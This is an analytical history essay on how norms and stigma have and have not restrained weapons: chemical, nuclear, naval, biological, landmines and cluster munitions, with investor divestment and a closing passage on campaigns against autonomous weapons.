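Governments extended the norm against poison gas from use to possession through the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. The United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023. But penalties for the worst violations since 1945 have been very uneven.

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s, and its chemical attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in March 1988 killed up to 5,000 people. The UN Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons but imposed no sanctions for it. Many governments wanted Iran to lose the war, and the United States at first suggested that Iran shared the blame for Halabja.

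Syria's government met a stronger response. In August 2013 it attacked Ghouta, near Damascus, with the nerve agent sarin, killing more than 1,400 people by the American government's estimate. President Obama had called chemical weapons a "red line", but the British parliament voted against military action and Congress seemed likely to do the same. Russia and the United States then agreed that Syria would join the convention and surrender its stockpile, and Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The threat of force probably mattered at least as much as shame, but Obama would hardly have made that threat without the norm, since the government had already killed far more people with conventional weapons without provoking a similar one.

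Syria had not surrendered all its chemical weapons. It continued to drop chlorine and used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, after which the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at an airbase. American, British and French forces struck again after an attack on Douma in 2018. In 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights. The attacks had continued after the first penalties, and Russia protected its ally Syria by vetoing the renewal of a UN investigation. Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government promised to help inspectors find what remained.

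The norm against chemical weapons is also under strain in Ukraine. The United States accused Russia in 2024 of using the choking agent chloropicrin, and the Dutch and German intelligence services said in 2025 that Russian use of chemical agents had become widespread. Russia denies this, and in doing so at least acknowledges the rule, much as Syria did. But other governments have responded mainly by sanctioning individuals and military units involved in a war for which they were already punishing Russia.

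### Russian nuclear threats since 2022

Tannenwald observed that by 1991 American nuclear threats had become vaguer than they were during the Cold War. Russia's recent threats reverse that trend. Goddard and Larkin describe how Vladimir Putin has used nuclear threats since invading Ukraine in 2022 to discourage American and European support for Kyiv. In September 2022 he said he was not bluffing, and days later he said the United States had set a precedent by using nuclear weapons against Japan.

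In *War* (2024), the journalist Bob Woodward reports an American intelligence estimate that put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 50 per cent if Ukraine surrounded Russian forces in Kherson. The United States warned Russia of catastrophic consequences. China and India also expressed disapproval, and in November 2022 the G20, of which Russia is a member, called the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Russia withdrew from Kherson that month without using nuclear weapons. William Burns, the director of the CIA, said that Chinese and Indian concern had affected Russian thinking, but without access to Russian records nobody can tell how much that concern mattered compared with the American warning or doubts that nuclear weapons would be militarily useful.

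Ukraine has repeatedly acted as if Russia would not use nuclear weapons. It invaded Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 and damaged nuclear-capable Russian bombers in a drone attack in June 2025. Tannenwald saw similar confidence in earlier attacks on nuclear states, such as Argentina's seizure of the Falklands, and suggested that the norm against nuclear use helped to explain it. Russia lowered its declared threshold for nuclear use in November 2024, but when Ukraine fired American missiles into Russia the same week, Russia replied with a new missile that carried no nuclear warhead.

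Some Russians have questioned the taboo. Sergei Karaganov, a foreign-policy expert close to the government, proposed in 2023 that Russia be ready to strike a European country with nuclear weapons to restore other countries' fear of such weapons. Several of his Russian colleagues publicly objected. He made the proposal openly, which suggests a weaker taboo than the one Cohen found in Washington, where officials were afraid even to study the question.

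By October 2026, nuclear weapons had not been used in war for 81 years, but several of the restraints on their use had weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. More than 120 countries had backed a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear state had joined it. Nearly all the nuclear states were modernising their arsenals. Some of the new weapons were smaller and more precise, which could make a leader who objects mainly to killing civilians more willing to use them.

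## Historical cases: campaigns against arms races themselves

The norms against using gas and nuclear weapons left states free to build both. Other campaigns have condemned the building, testing or selling of weapons, and these are the closest precedents for a norm on the pace of development. These campaigns gained strength after the First World War, when many people in the victorious countries blamed the war partly on the arms races before it.

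### The Washington naval limits

By 1921 former allies were in a new arms race. The United States was building a fleet to surpass Britain's, and Japan was trying to keep up with the Americans. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) describes war-weary voters who feared both another arms race and large peacetime military budgets.

President Harding wanted to finish the warships the United States was building, but Senator William Borah proposed a conference on cutting naval construction. Congress backed Borah so overwhelmingly that Harding had to call one, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. Harding said privately that he would talk sweetly to the other powers at first, but "if it's a race, then the United States is going to go to it". On 12 November 1921 his secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised the delegates by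 listing the ships he wanted each navy to give up.

Five powers signed the resulting treaty in February 1922. It limited the battleships of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, allowed France and Italy about a third as much as Britain, and stopped most new battleship construction for ten years. Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012) puts the tonnage given up at 771,000 for the United States, 591,000 for Britain and 415,000 for Japan. There were no inspectors, but governments had to tell each other the size and dates of new ships, and otherwise relied on naval attachés and spies. This was workable because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide.

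Cost explains much of the agreement. Britain's economy shrank by nearly 10 per cent in 1921, and Japan's navy took almost a third of the national budget. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the Japanese navy minister, had planned a fleet of sixteen modern capital ships, but admitted that he could not build it and wanted a chance to scrap the plan. Matthew Costlow, a former Pentagon official, concludes that arms control usually ratifies decisions that governments have already made. That describes Katō better than Harding, who gave up ships he wanted and his country could have afforded. Public disapproval seems to have changed American policy, though voters in a recession objected to the expense as well as to the arms race.

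Competition then moved to ships whose numbers the treaty did not limit. Each navy could build as many cruisers as it liked, provided that none exceeded 10,000 tons, and Japan soon had the best. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines too.

### Why the naval limits lapsed

The Washington treaty slowed the race by fixing a ranking of navies, in which Japan came third. Japan gained a good deal from the treaty, which also stopped the United States and Britain from strengthening most of their bases in the western Pacific. But many of Japan's naval officers saw the ratio as a humiliation. On the day Japan accepted it, one of them, Admiral Katō Kanji, shouted with tears in his eyes that war with America had begun.

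Nationalists and officers who shared this resentment gained power in the 1930s, and extremists murdered politicians who favoured restraint. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty. Its ambassador told the American government that Japan wanted to end the ratio system (*The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*). In a statement from Tokyo, preserved in the newspaper archive Papers Past, Japan proposed a common upper limit for all the powers instead. The others refused. The Washington limits ended on 31 December 1936, and Japan secretly began building the world's largest battleships.

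Critics charge that the norm restrained only the countries that believed in it. Costlow points out that Congress was reluctant to pay for new warships because later agreements might limit or reduce them, and that the United States sometimes built less than the treaties allowed for fear of provoking a race. Japan did not reciprocate, and American restraint may have tempted the Japanese navy to race. In a September 1941 document, the Japanese government warned that the American navy would overtake Japan's after the following autumn, which gave Japan a reason to attack soon.

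Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in 1930, replied that Congress and the president, with public support, had prevented ships from being built, and that the treaty had not. This defends the treaty but not the norm, since the critics blame the public's dislike of naval spending. A better defence is that the limits also held Japan back for more than a decade. Katō Tomosaburō had valued them because they constrained two much richer rivals. Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history blog, concedes that cheating was extensive but still considers the criticism unfair. The criticism is strongest for the years after 1934, when Britain and the United States rearmed slowly even though Japan had announced that it was leaving the treaty system.

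### Merchants of death

Some campaigners blamed the arms race on the companies that profited from it. The 1919 Covenant of the League of Nations had already called the private manufacture of weapons "open to grave objection". The foreign secretary told the Commons that a League commission had drafted a convention on the subject (Hansard, 1930), but governments never adopted one.

The campaign went further in the United States, where Dorothy Detzer, a lobbyist for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, asked Senator Gerald Nye and two colleagues to start an investigation of the munitions industry, according to Spartacus Educational's *Munitions Investigating Committee*. The phrase "merchants of death" spread in 1934 with a bestselling book of almost the same name, which The American Conservative's *Merchants of Death* describes as more even-tempered than its title. Nye's committee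 held 93 hearings and questioned more than 200 witnesses between September 1934 and February 1936. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, it found ample evidence that the industry had profited handsomely from the First World War, but little evidence that it had conspired to bring the country into the war.

Although there was no conspiracy, the hearings encouraged new laws. From 1935, Neutrality Acts stopped American companies from selling arms to countries at war, and a government board licensed exports. Most of the committee's members also wanted the government to take over much of the arms industry, but Congress declined. American officials could enforce the embargo against American sellers, but it had no effect on factories in Germany or Japan. It also barred sales to countries under attack as well as to their attackers. Congress repealed the embargo in November 1939, two months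 after Germany invaded Poland.

The stigma on profiting from arms outlasted the embargo. Nye's committee had questioned the chemical company DuPont, which the government later asked to build plutonium works for the atomic bomb. DuPont had learned to avoid looking like a profiteer, so it accepted a fee of one dollar above its costs. The work on the bomb went ahead, which suggests that shame about who makes money from a weapon may do little to slow the weapon's development. Later campaigns against arms makers targeted particular weapons.

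### Biological weapons: a ban without inspections

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. The announcement followed protests against American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Thousands of sheep had also died in Utah in 1968 after the army tested a nerve agent nearby, which drew attention to its chemical and biological work. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Henry Kissinger, had lobbied the White House against biological weapons.

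*A Farewell to Germs* (2002), by Jonathan Tucker, shows that officials also had practical reasons for the decision. Germs act slowly and unpredictably, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that the country would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Meselson argued that such cheap weapons would mainly help weak countries threaten strong ones, so the leading power had an interest in ending the competition. The weapons did have military potential, since trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that they could infect people across very large areas. Protest probably helped to bring the question to Nixon, but having nuclear weapons made it easy for him to give up germ weapons.

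The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extended the ban to every country that joined. Members may not develop, make or keep germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people at its height. Much of the work was done at Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, which Meselson found plausible until he led an investigation there in the 1990s. The director of a Biopreparat institute defected to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin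 admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas report that many Soviet officials did not believe the Americans had stopped developing biological weapons. Leading scientists also persuaded the government that genetic engineering would produce new weapons and that funding the work would revive Soviet biology. The Americans had stopped, but they could not prove it because a weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory. Two of the conditions that theorists consider important were therefore missing: outsiders could not see breaches, and Soviet leaders did not expect their rival to comply. Disapproval gave those leaders a reason to hide the program but apparently was not enough to make them end it.

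This case supports the criticism of one-sided norms better than the naval treaties do. But the United States gave up a weapon it did not need, so it lost little by its restraint even when the other side cheated.

### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread radioactive fallout over Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Campaigners began to demand an end to testing. The chemist Linus Pauling collected the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists, and parents in St Louis donated their children's baby teeth so that researchers could measure their levels of strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests.

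In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing while they negotiated, without a treaty or inspections. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and within two months set off the largest explosion ever made. The United States resumed within weeks of the first new Soviet test. The speed of the Soviet programme suggested that the Soviet Union had prepared during the pause, which made later promises to wait harder to believe.

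The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. Negotiations for a complete ban failed because the two sides could not agree on inspections. Underground explosions can resemble earthquakes, so the Americans wanted seven inspections a year, but Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered at most three. More than a hundred countries soon signed the treaty. France and China did not, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

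The three original parties moved their tests underground. To win military support for the treaty, President Kennedy promised a vigorous underground programme, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. Public protest still declined. This case fits well with Keck and Sikkink's view that norms spread most easily when they protect people from bodily harm. Parents objected to radiation in their children's milk, and the treaty removed most of it without slowing the arms race much.

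### The freeze and the missiles in Europe

The nuclear freeze movement opposed the arms race itself. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence analyst, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and aircraft designed to carry them. Each side would check the other mainly by satellite. Supporters thought a complete halt would be easier to verify than a numerical limit, because any new missile would be a violation.

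The freeze was a simple idea and became very popular. Up to a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, and voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums that autumn. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but later that month it released money for the new MX missile. The Senate rejected the freeze, and neither government ever adopted it. President Reagan objected that it would preserve a Soviet advantage, which was in effect the Japanese admirals' complaint that a halt fixes the ranking as it stands when the halt begins.

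The movement may have affected policy indirectly. In April 1982 Reagan said in a radio address that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and told protesters that he was with them. He had already offered to cancel the deployment of new American missiles in Europe, where millions were protesting against them, if the Soviet Union scrapped its own intermediate-range missiles. Moscow refused, as some of his officials had expected, and the American missiles began to arrive in late 1983.

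Four years later Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to eliminate these missiles. Under the 1987 treaty, the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Inspectors from each country visited the other's bases and watched the destruction, under rules far more intrusive than any in the earlier treaties. For at least one class of weapon, the treaty achieved what the freeze campaign had demanded.

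### Who deserves the credit

Lawrence Wittner, in his three-volume history *The Struggle Against the Bomb* (1993–2003), credits protesters with much of governments' restraint. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, thought that Linus Pauling and two protest groups had done more to move Kennedy towards the 1963 test ban treaty than the arms-control experts inside the government. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had co-founded one of the groups, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders only months earlier, and Kennedy also hoped that a test ban would hinder China's efforts to build a bomb.

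Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) gives more credit to scientists who worked across the Cold War divide, and describes how they influenced Soviet leaders through private meetings and personal friendships. Outsiders had few ways to reach Soviet policymakers, but someone who gained the leader's confidence could change policy quickly. Outsiders could get a hearing more easily in Washington, but it was much harder for them to get a decision there.

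Gorbachev's pause in nuclear testing strongly supports Evangelista's argument. It began in August 1985 and lasted about eighteen months, although the United States kept testing throughout. In 1986 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, who advised Gorbachev, arranged for American scientists to place seismometers near the main Soviet test site, to show that each side could check the other's compliance with a ban. Scientists also argued that the Soviet Union could counter Reagan's planned missile defences cheaply. Their argument made it easier for Gorbachev to stop insisting on limits to those defences and to sign the 1987 treaty.

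Many of Reagan's officials believed that their firmness had produced the treaty. The Soviet government had refused to scrap its missiles until American ones were in Europe, and protesters had tried to stop that deployment. In a 2000 article, the political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth instead emphasise economic decline, arguing that the Soviet Union could no longer afford the competition. Costlow observes that Reagan's approach to arms control changed little between 1983 and 1987, while Soviet politics changed dramatically when Gorbachev took power.

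Costlow's point makes it hard to give one side's policy all the credit. Gorbachev's two predecessors faced much the same economy and American pressure but did not accept the offer. Economic weakness also doesn't easily explain the testing pause, which saved little money. Economic decline probably made Soviet leaders want some relief from the arms race, and the scientists influenced the form of relief that Gorbachev chose. Western protest had its clearest effect on what Western governments offered, since a proposal to remove a whole class of missiles was partly a response to the demonstrations.

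### After New START

The 1987 treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. China, which the treaty did not bind, had meanwhile built many missiles of the same type. This left New START, a 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed inspections. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the limits.

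New START expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. A later article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Садитесь, тройка!*, said that the United States and Russia had no formal limits, no informal understandings and no negotiations on new ones for the first time since the 1970s. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep the treaty's numerical limits for a while, but the American government was not interested because it did not want to restrict its arsenal while China was expanding its own.

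Restraint on testing has lasted longer, although the treaty that would ban all nuclear tests has never taken effect. According to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем*, countries carried out about 2,000 tests before the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in 1996, and just over ten afterwards. By 2026, 179 countries had ratified it. But it cannot take effect until 44 specific countries ratify it, and the United States and China are among those that have only signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position.

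On 30 October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear weapons testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) notes that it was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or test flights of missiles. Thanh Niên's *Mỹ thử nghiệm nổ ngầm dưới lòng đất với mục đích gì?* reports that the American government has also accused China of a secret nuclear test in June 2020, and that China calls the accusation a baseless pretext for renewed American testing. An underground explosion in Nevada on 30 September 2026 used only chemical explosives, and NNSA (2026), the American nuclear weapons agency, said it was meant to improve the detection of small nuclear tests.

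The pause in nuclear testing rests on self-interest as well as a norm. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports a consensus among specialists that other countries would follow an American test and use the chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge. The United States has carried out more tests than any other country, so a general halt protects its lead and gives it a selfish reason to comply, which the Japanese navy lacked in 1934.

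On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on this 41 years earlier (Croucher, 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*). The three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date, and *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports no mention of negotiations to reduce their arsenals. Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*). China wants the other two to make substantial cuts before it accepts any limit, because a halt now would leave it far behind.

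## Treaties and investors: landmines, cluster munitions and their makers

In 1990 antipersonnel mines were ordinary army equipment, cheap and widely used. By the end of 1997 most of the world's governments had signed a treaty banning them, although the United States, Russia and China had not. Later campaigns followed this example and sought treaties banning other weapons, first cluster munitions and then nuclear and autonomous weapons.

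### How an ordinary weapon became shameful

Six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and a foundation of American Vietnam veterans, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. *Landmine Monitor 2025* (International Campaign to Ban Landmines, 2025) recounts that the founders had seen the effects of mines in the countries where they worked. A mine explodes under whoever steps on it, sometimes decades after a war has ended. Estimates at the time put the dead and injured at about 26,000 a year. Campaigners claimed that more than 100 million mines lay in the ground, a figure many deminers later thought far too high, but surgical records from Red Cross hospitals were harder to dispute.

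Campaigners also denied that armies needed mines. Some retired officers agreed, so officials who wanted to keep mines had to argue with military men as well as aid workers. In 1996 the Red Cross published *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, in which a retired British brigadier examined 26 conflicts since 1940 and found that antipersonnel mines had decided none of them. The same year, fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition in the Gulf War, told President Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible.

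Diplomats first discussed mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, so a single country could block a ban. In May 1996 they agreed only to restrict mines. That October Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, surprised a meeting in Ottawa by inviting governments to return in December 1997 and sign a complete ban. Governments negotiated the text in Oslo under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. The American delegation asked for an exception for Korea and withdrew when it failed to get one, but it could not block the ban.

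Members of the Mine Ban Treaty may not use, make, keep or transfer antipersonnel mines under any circumstances. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land. The treaty has no standing inspectorate, and the campaign to ban landmines does much of the monitoring through its annual report, Landmine Monitor, whose researchers read official declarations, procurement notices and soldiers' posts on social media. Much of the public evidence on compliance therefore comes from people who want the ban to succeed, though they report its failures in detail.

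### Conduct outside the treaty

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Countries that never joined are a better test of whether disapproval restrains countries, since the treaty does not bind them.

Many of the 51 states that have produced antipersonnel mines have since stopped. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) still listed twelve as producers, all outside the Mine Ban Treaty, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be making or developing mines. The other eight were listed because they had never promised to stop. Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States had ended production without joining the treaty.

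Trade changed even more. At least nine countries outside the treaty, including Russia and China, formally suspended exports. Monitoring began in 1999, and researchers found no conclusive case of one state supplying mines to another until November 2024. The record may be incomplete, because deminers in Afghanistan cleared Iranian mines stamped 1999 and 2000, although Iran said it had stopped exporting mines in 1997.

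Nearly all of the estimated fall in stockpiles comes from a correction to the figure for China. The campaign estimated that countries outside the treaty held about 160 million mines in 1999 and may now hold fewer than 50 million. But its figure for China was 110 million until China said in 2014 that it had fewer than five million.

The norm did least to restrain governments at war. Russia and Myanmar used mines extensively in 2024 and 2025, and Iran and North Korea reportedly laid them along their borders. Even so, few governments defend mines themselves. In December 2024, 173 states voted for the annual United Nations resolution supporting the treaty, 14 abstained and only Russia voted against. India, Pakistan and South Korea said they shared the treaty's humanitarian aims but had unique security needs. Singapore, which has not joined the treaty, voted in favour.

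Armies may also have lost interest in mines for military reasons. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's armed forces said that he had far more efficient weapons and that mines did little against armoured units. If most armies agreed, they sacrificed little by giving up mines. The end of the export trade is better evidence of stigma, because some governments and many armed groups still wanted mines and would have paid for them. But a mine can sell for a few dollars, which also made the trade easy to abandon.

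### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs, and those that fail to explode lie on the ground like mines. Israel's heavy use of them in southern Lebanon in 2006 gave campaigners fresh evidence of the harm. When the consensus forum again failed to agree on a ban, Norway started separate negotiations, and governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008. Campaigners could present the unexploded bombs as effectively landmines, which made this a clear case of grafting.

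The United States, Russia and China stayed outside this treaty too. In 2008 the Pentagon promised that after 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded, but it dropped the promise in 2017. Both sides have used cluster munitions in Ukraine since 2022. In July 2023 President Biden agreed to send American cluster munitions to Ukraine, which was short of artillery shells, and called it a very difficult decision. The stigma evidently made him uncomfortable but did not stop him. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the convention.

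### Makers and their investors

The American campaign of the 1930s attacked arms makers as a class. Later campaigns asked investors to avoid only the makers of particular weapons, so a fund could comply and still own most of the industry. Norway's state oil fund excluded Singapore Technologies Engineering over landmines in 2002, and in 2005 it excluded several makers of cluster munitions, including Lockheed Martin and Raytheon. It published their names and its reasons, so the companies received bad publicity as well as losing a shareholder. In 2007 Belgium made it illegal to finance the makers of cluster munitions.

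Textron, an American manufacturer that Norway had also excluded, announced in August 2016 that it would stop making cluster bombs. It blamed falling orders and a political climate that made export approval hard to get. A few months earlier, the White House had held up deliveries to Saudi Arabia, which was using Textron's bombs in Yemen. The company seems to have stopped because it was losing customers. Stigma contributed, but mainly by making the American government reluctant to approve sales. Norway's fund had excluded Textron years earlier, and production had continued.

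Singapore Technologies Engineering is a clearer case, since Singapore belongs to neither treaty. The company, which has links to the government, said in November 2015 that it no longer designed, made or sold antipersonnel mines. It also gave up cluster munitions, although Singapore's government still defends its right to acquire such weapons.

In *Asset divestment as a response to media attacks in stigmatized industries* (2015), Rodolphe Durand and Jean-Philippe Vergne examined whether arms companies were more likely to sell arms businesses after hostile media coverage. Attacks on the company itself had the largest effect, followed by attacks on companies in the same part of the industry and then attacks on arms companies in other parts. Durand and Vergne reason that companies in a disreputable trade avoid drawing attention to their part in it, so they may prefer selling to defending themselves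 publicly. We would expect this order if disgrace spreads by association. But newspapers may write most about companies already in trouble, which have other reasons to sell.

Weapons production can continue after a company sells the business. The South Korean conglomerate Hanwha manufactured antipersonnel mines as late as 2011 and also made cluster munitions, which put off foreign investors. In 2020 it moved the cluster munitions business into a separate company, Korea Defense Industry, and sold it. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, the new company displayed artillery shells filled with antipersonnel mines at a trade fair in October 2024, and a government budget schedules mass production for 2030 and 2031. The sale improved Hanwha's standing but left South Korea with a manufacturer that has much less reputation to lose.

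### The withdrawals of 2025

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and Finland announced two weeks later that it would leave too. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has mined Ukraine heavily. By February 2026 all five had left, the first countries to do so. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, and that Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining the treaty in 2012.

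The armed forces of three of these countries had recently seen no need for mines. Latvia's advised against withdrawal in January 2024. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the army could defend the country without leaving the treaty, and the Finnish forces had said in 2022 that mines were not a critical capability. The ministers did not claim to need mines either, but asked for "flexibility and freedom of choice". Withdrawal looks more like a signal of resolve than a response to new military evidence, although Russian minefields had provided some such evidence by helping to stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023.

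The treaty does not allow a country to withdraw during a war, so Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it would suspend the treaty until the war ended. The justification in a draft law was that circumstances had fundamentally changed, because Ukraine had joined while relying on Russia's 1994 promise not to attack it. The campaign replies that the treaty applies in every war, whoever started it. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) calls the suspension unlawful.

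Three months before the announcement, Ukraine's official report to the treaty's members said in capital letters that the country did not produce antipersonnel mines. At the time, Ukrainian volunteers were raising money online to 3D-print 10,000 mines for drones to drop. The government has since moved from denying a breach to justifying one, which is usually a sign that a norm has weakened. But it justifies the breach only as a response to the current invasion, and has not claimed that mines are acceptable in general.

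American landmine policy has changed with almost every president. The first Trump administration lifted President Obama's restrictions in 2020, and Biden restored them in 2022. In November 2024 Biden announced a shipment of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, which contradicted his own policy and an export suspension dating from 1992. At least 29 countries and the European Union expressed concern, but this had no visible effect, and a second shipment followed in December. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) reports that the second Trump administration has again reversed earlier limits. It also quotes the campaign's finding that American aircraft may have scattered antivehicle mines, which the treaty does not cover, in or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026.

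### One frontier or the whole norm

Casualties from mines and other unexploded weapons rose from 6,279 in 2024 to at least 6,929 in 2025, but this is only weak evidence that the ban is collapsing. Syria accounts for 587 of the 650 extra casualties, and the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the Syrian increase to people returning home after the fall of Assad's government. They were mostly walking onto land that fighters had mined years earlier. In Myanmar, where both sides still lay mines, the recorded number fell slightly.

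Elsewhere, governments still treat an accusation of using mines as serious. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines that had maimed Thai soldiers, and used the treaty's procedure for demanding an explanation. Cambodia insisted that the mines were old. An outside expert who studied photographs of the mines thought they had been in the ground for a few months at most. Both governments assumed that laying new mines would have been wrong. Lebanon has since joined the treaty during a conflict of its own, and by November 2026 no other member had joined the five in withdrawing. Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed in the treaty and criticised the withdrawals.

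The damage is therefore mostly regional, but serious there. The treaty's central claim was that no emergency justifies these weapons, and five respected democracies have rejected that claim with little harm to their reputations. All five had voted for the annual UN resolution and condemned Russia's use of mines. If officials act on a suggestion that Poland might export mines to its allies, the norm against the trade, which had changed the most, will weaken further.

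Investors have also returned to the arms industry. In 2021 the Swedish bank SEB barred its funds from owning shares in arms makers, but within weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine it decided to let some funds do so again. In 2025 the European Commission told investors that its rules on sustainable finance did not rule out defence companies, though it still treated weapons banned by treaty, such as cluster munitions, as a separate category. Disapproval of particular banned weapons has lasted better than disapproval of the whole industry. It may not affect the new mines much, because the Polish state owns Belma, the country's main mine maker, and does not depend on pension funds.

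### Shaming the nuclear powers

Some campaigners have applied the landmine method to nuclear weapons, which their owners prize. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which doctors and peace groups founded in 2007, deliberately applied academic work on stigma. Three conferences in 2013 and 2014 examined what nuclear explosions do to people and the environment. In July 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty that bans having nuclear weapons as well as using them. The nuclear powers stayed away from the negotiations.

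Sauer and Reveraert (2018), in *The potential stigmatizing effect of the Treaty*, explain that supporters did not expect the treaty to disarm anyone directly, but hoped that shame would reopen the debate inside nuclear-armed democracies and among their allies. Campaigners mostly speak of stigmatising the weapons, and officials of the nuclear powers also prefer that wording. Sauer and Reveraert think stigmatising the weapons makes little sense unless the stigma also falls on the governments, since the purpose is to change what governments do.

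Governments with nuclear weapons do not share the campaign's standard, because they regard the weapons as a sign of rank. In 2015 Boris Johnson, then mayor of London, wrote that without its nuclear submarines Britain would become "a kind of military capon". The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty strengthened this view by recognising five nuclear powers, the same five that hold vetoes in the UN Security Council. Sauer and Reveraert answer that nuclear weapons confer prestige only because people believe they do, and that people can change their minds. The ban's supporters are also much weaker than the governments they want to shame, and not every target has felt the shame so far. When campaigners called the allies of nuclear powers "weasels", some of those countries' diplomats adopted the name for themselves.

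The treaty had 75 members and another 26 signatories when its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, but Melissa Parke, who leads the campaign, said the treaty had influenced them anyway. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that she pointed to a new British inquiry into the treatment of nuclear test veterans and a French law that now compensates more victims of French tests. Even if the treaty did prompt these measures, they address the harm done by past tests and do not limit the arsenals.

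The nuclear powers have not moved towards disarmament under the older treaty either. In May 2026 its members failed to agree on a final document, as they had at the previous two reviews, while some nuclear states were enlarging their stockpiles, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The ban treaty may have had more effect on finance. In January 2018, six months after its adoption, the large Dutch pension fund ABP said it would sell its shares in makers of nuclear weapons. But governments pay for these weapons, and the main contractors can usually find other shareholders.

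### Autonomous weapons

The campaign against autonomous weapons comes closer to opposing a race because it tries to discredit a technology that armies are still developing. Once someone activates such a weapon, it can select a target and attack without further approval. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the person in charge may not know exactly what it will strike or when. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest.

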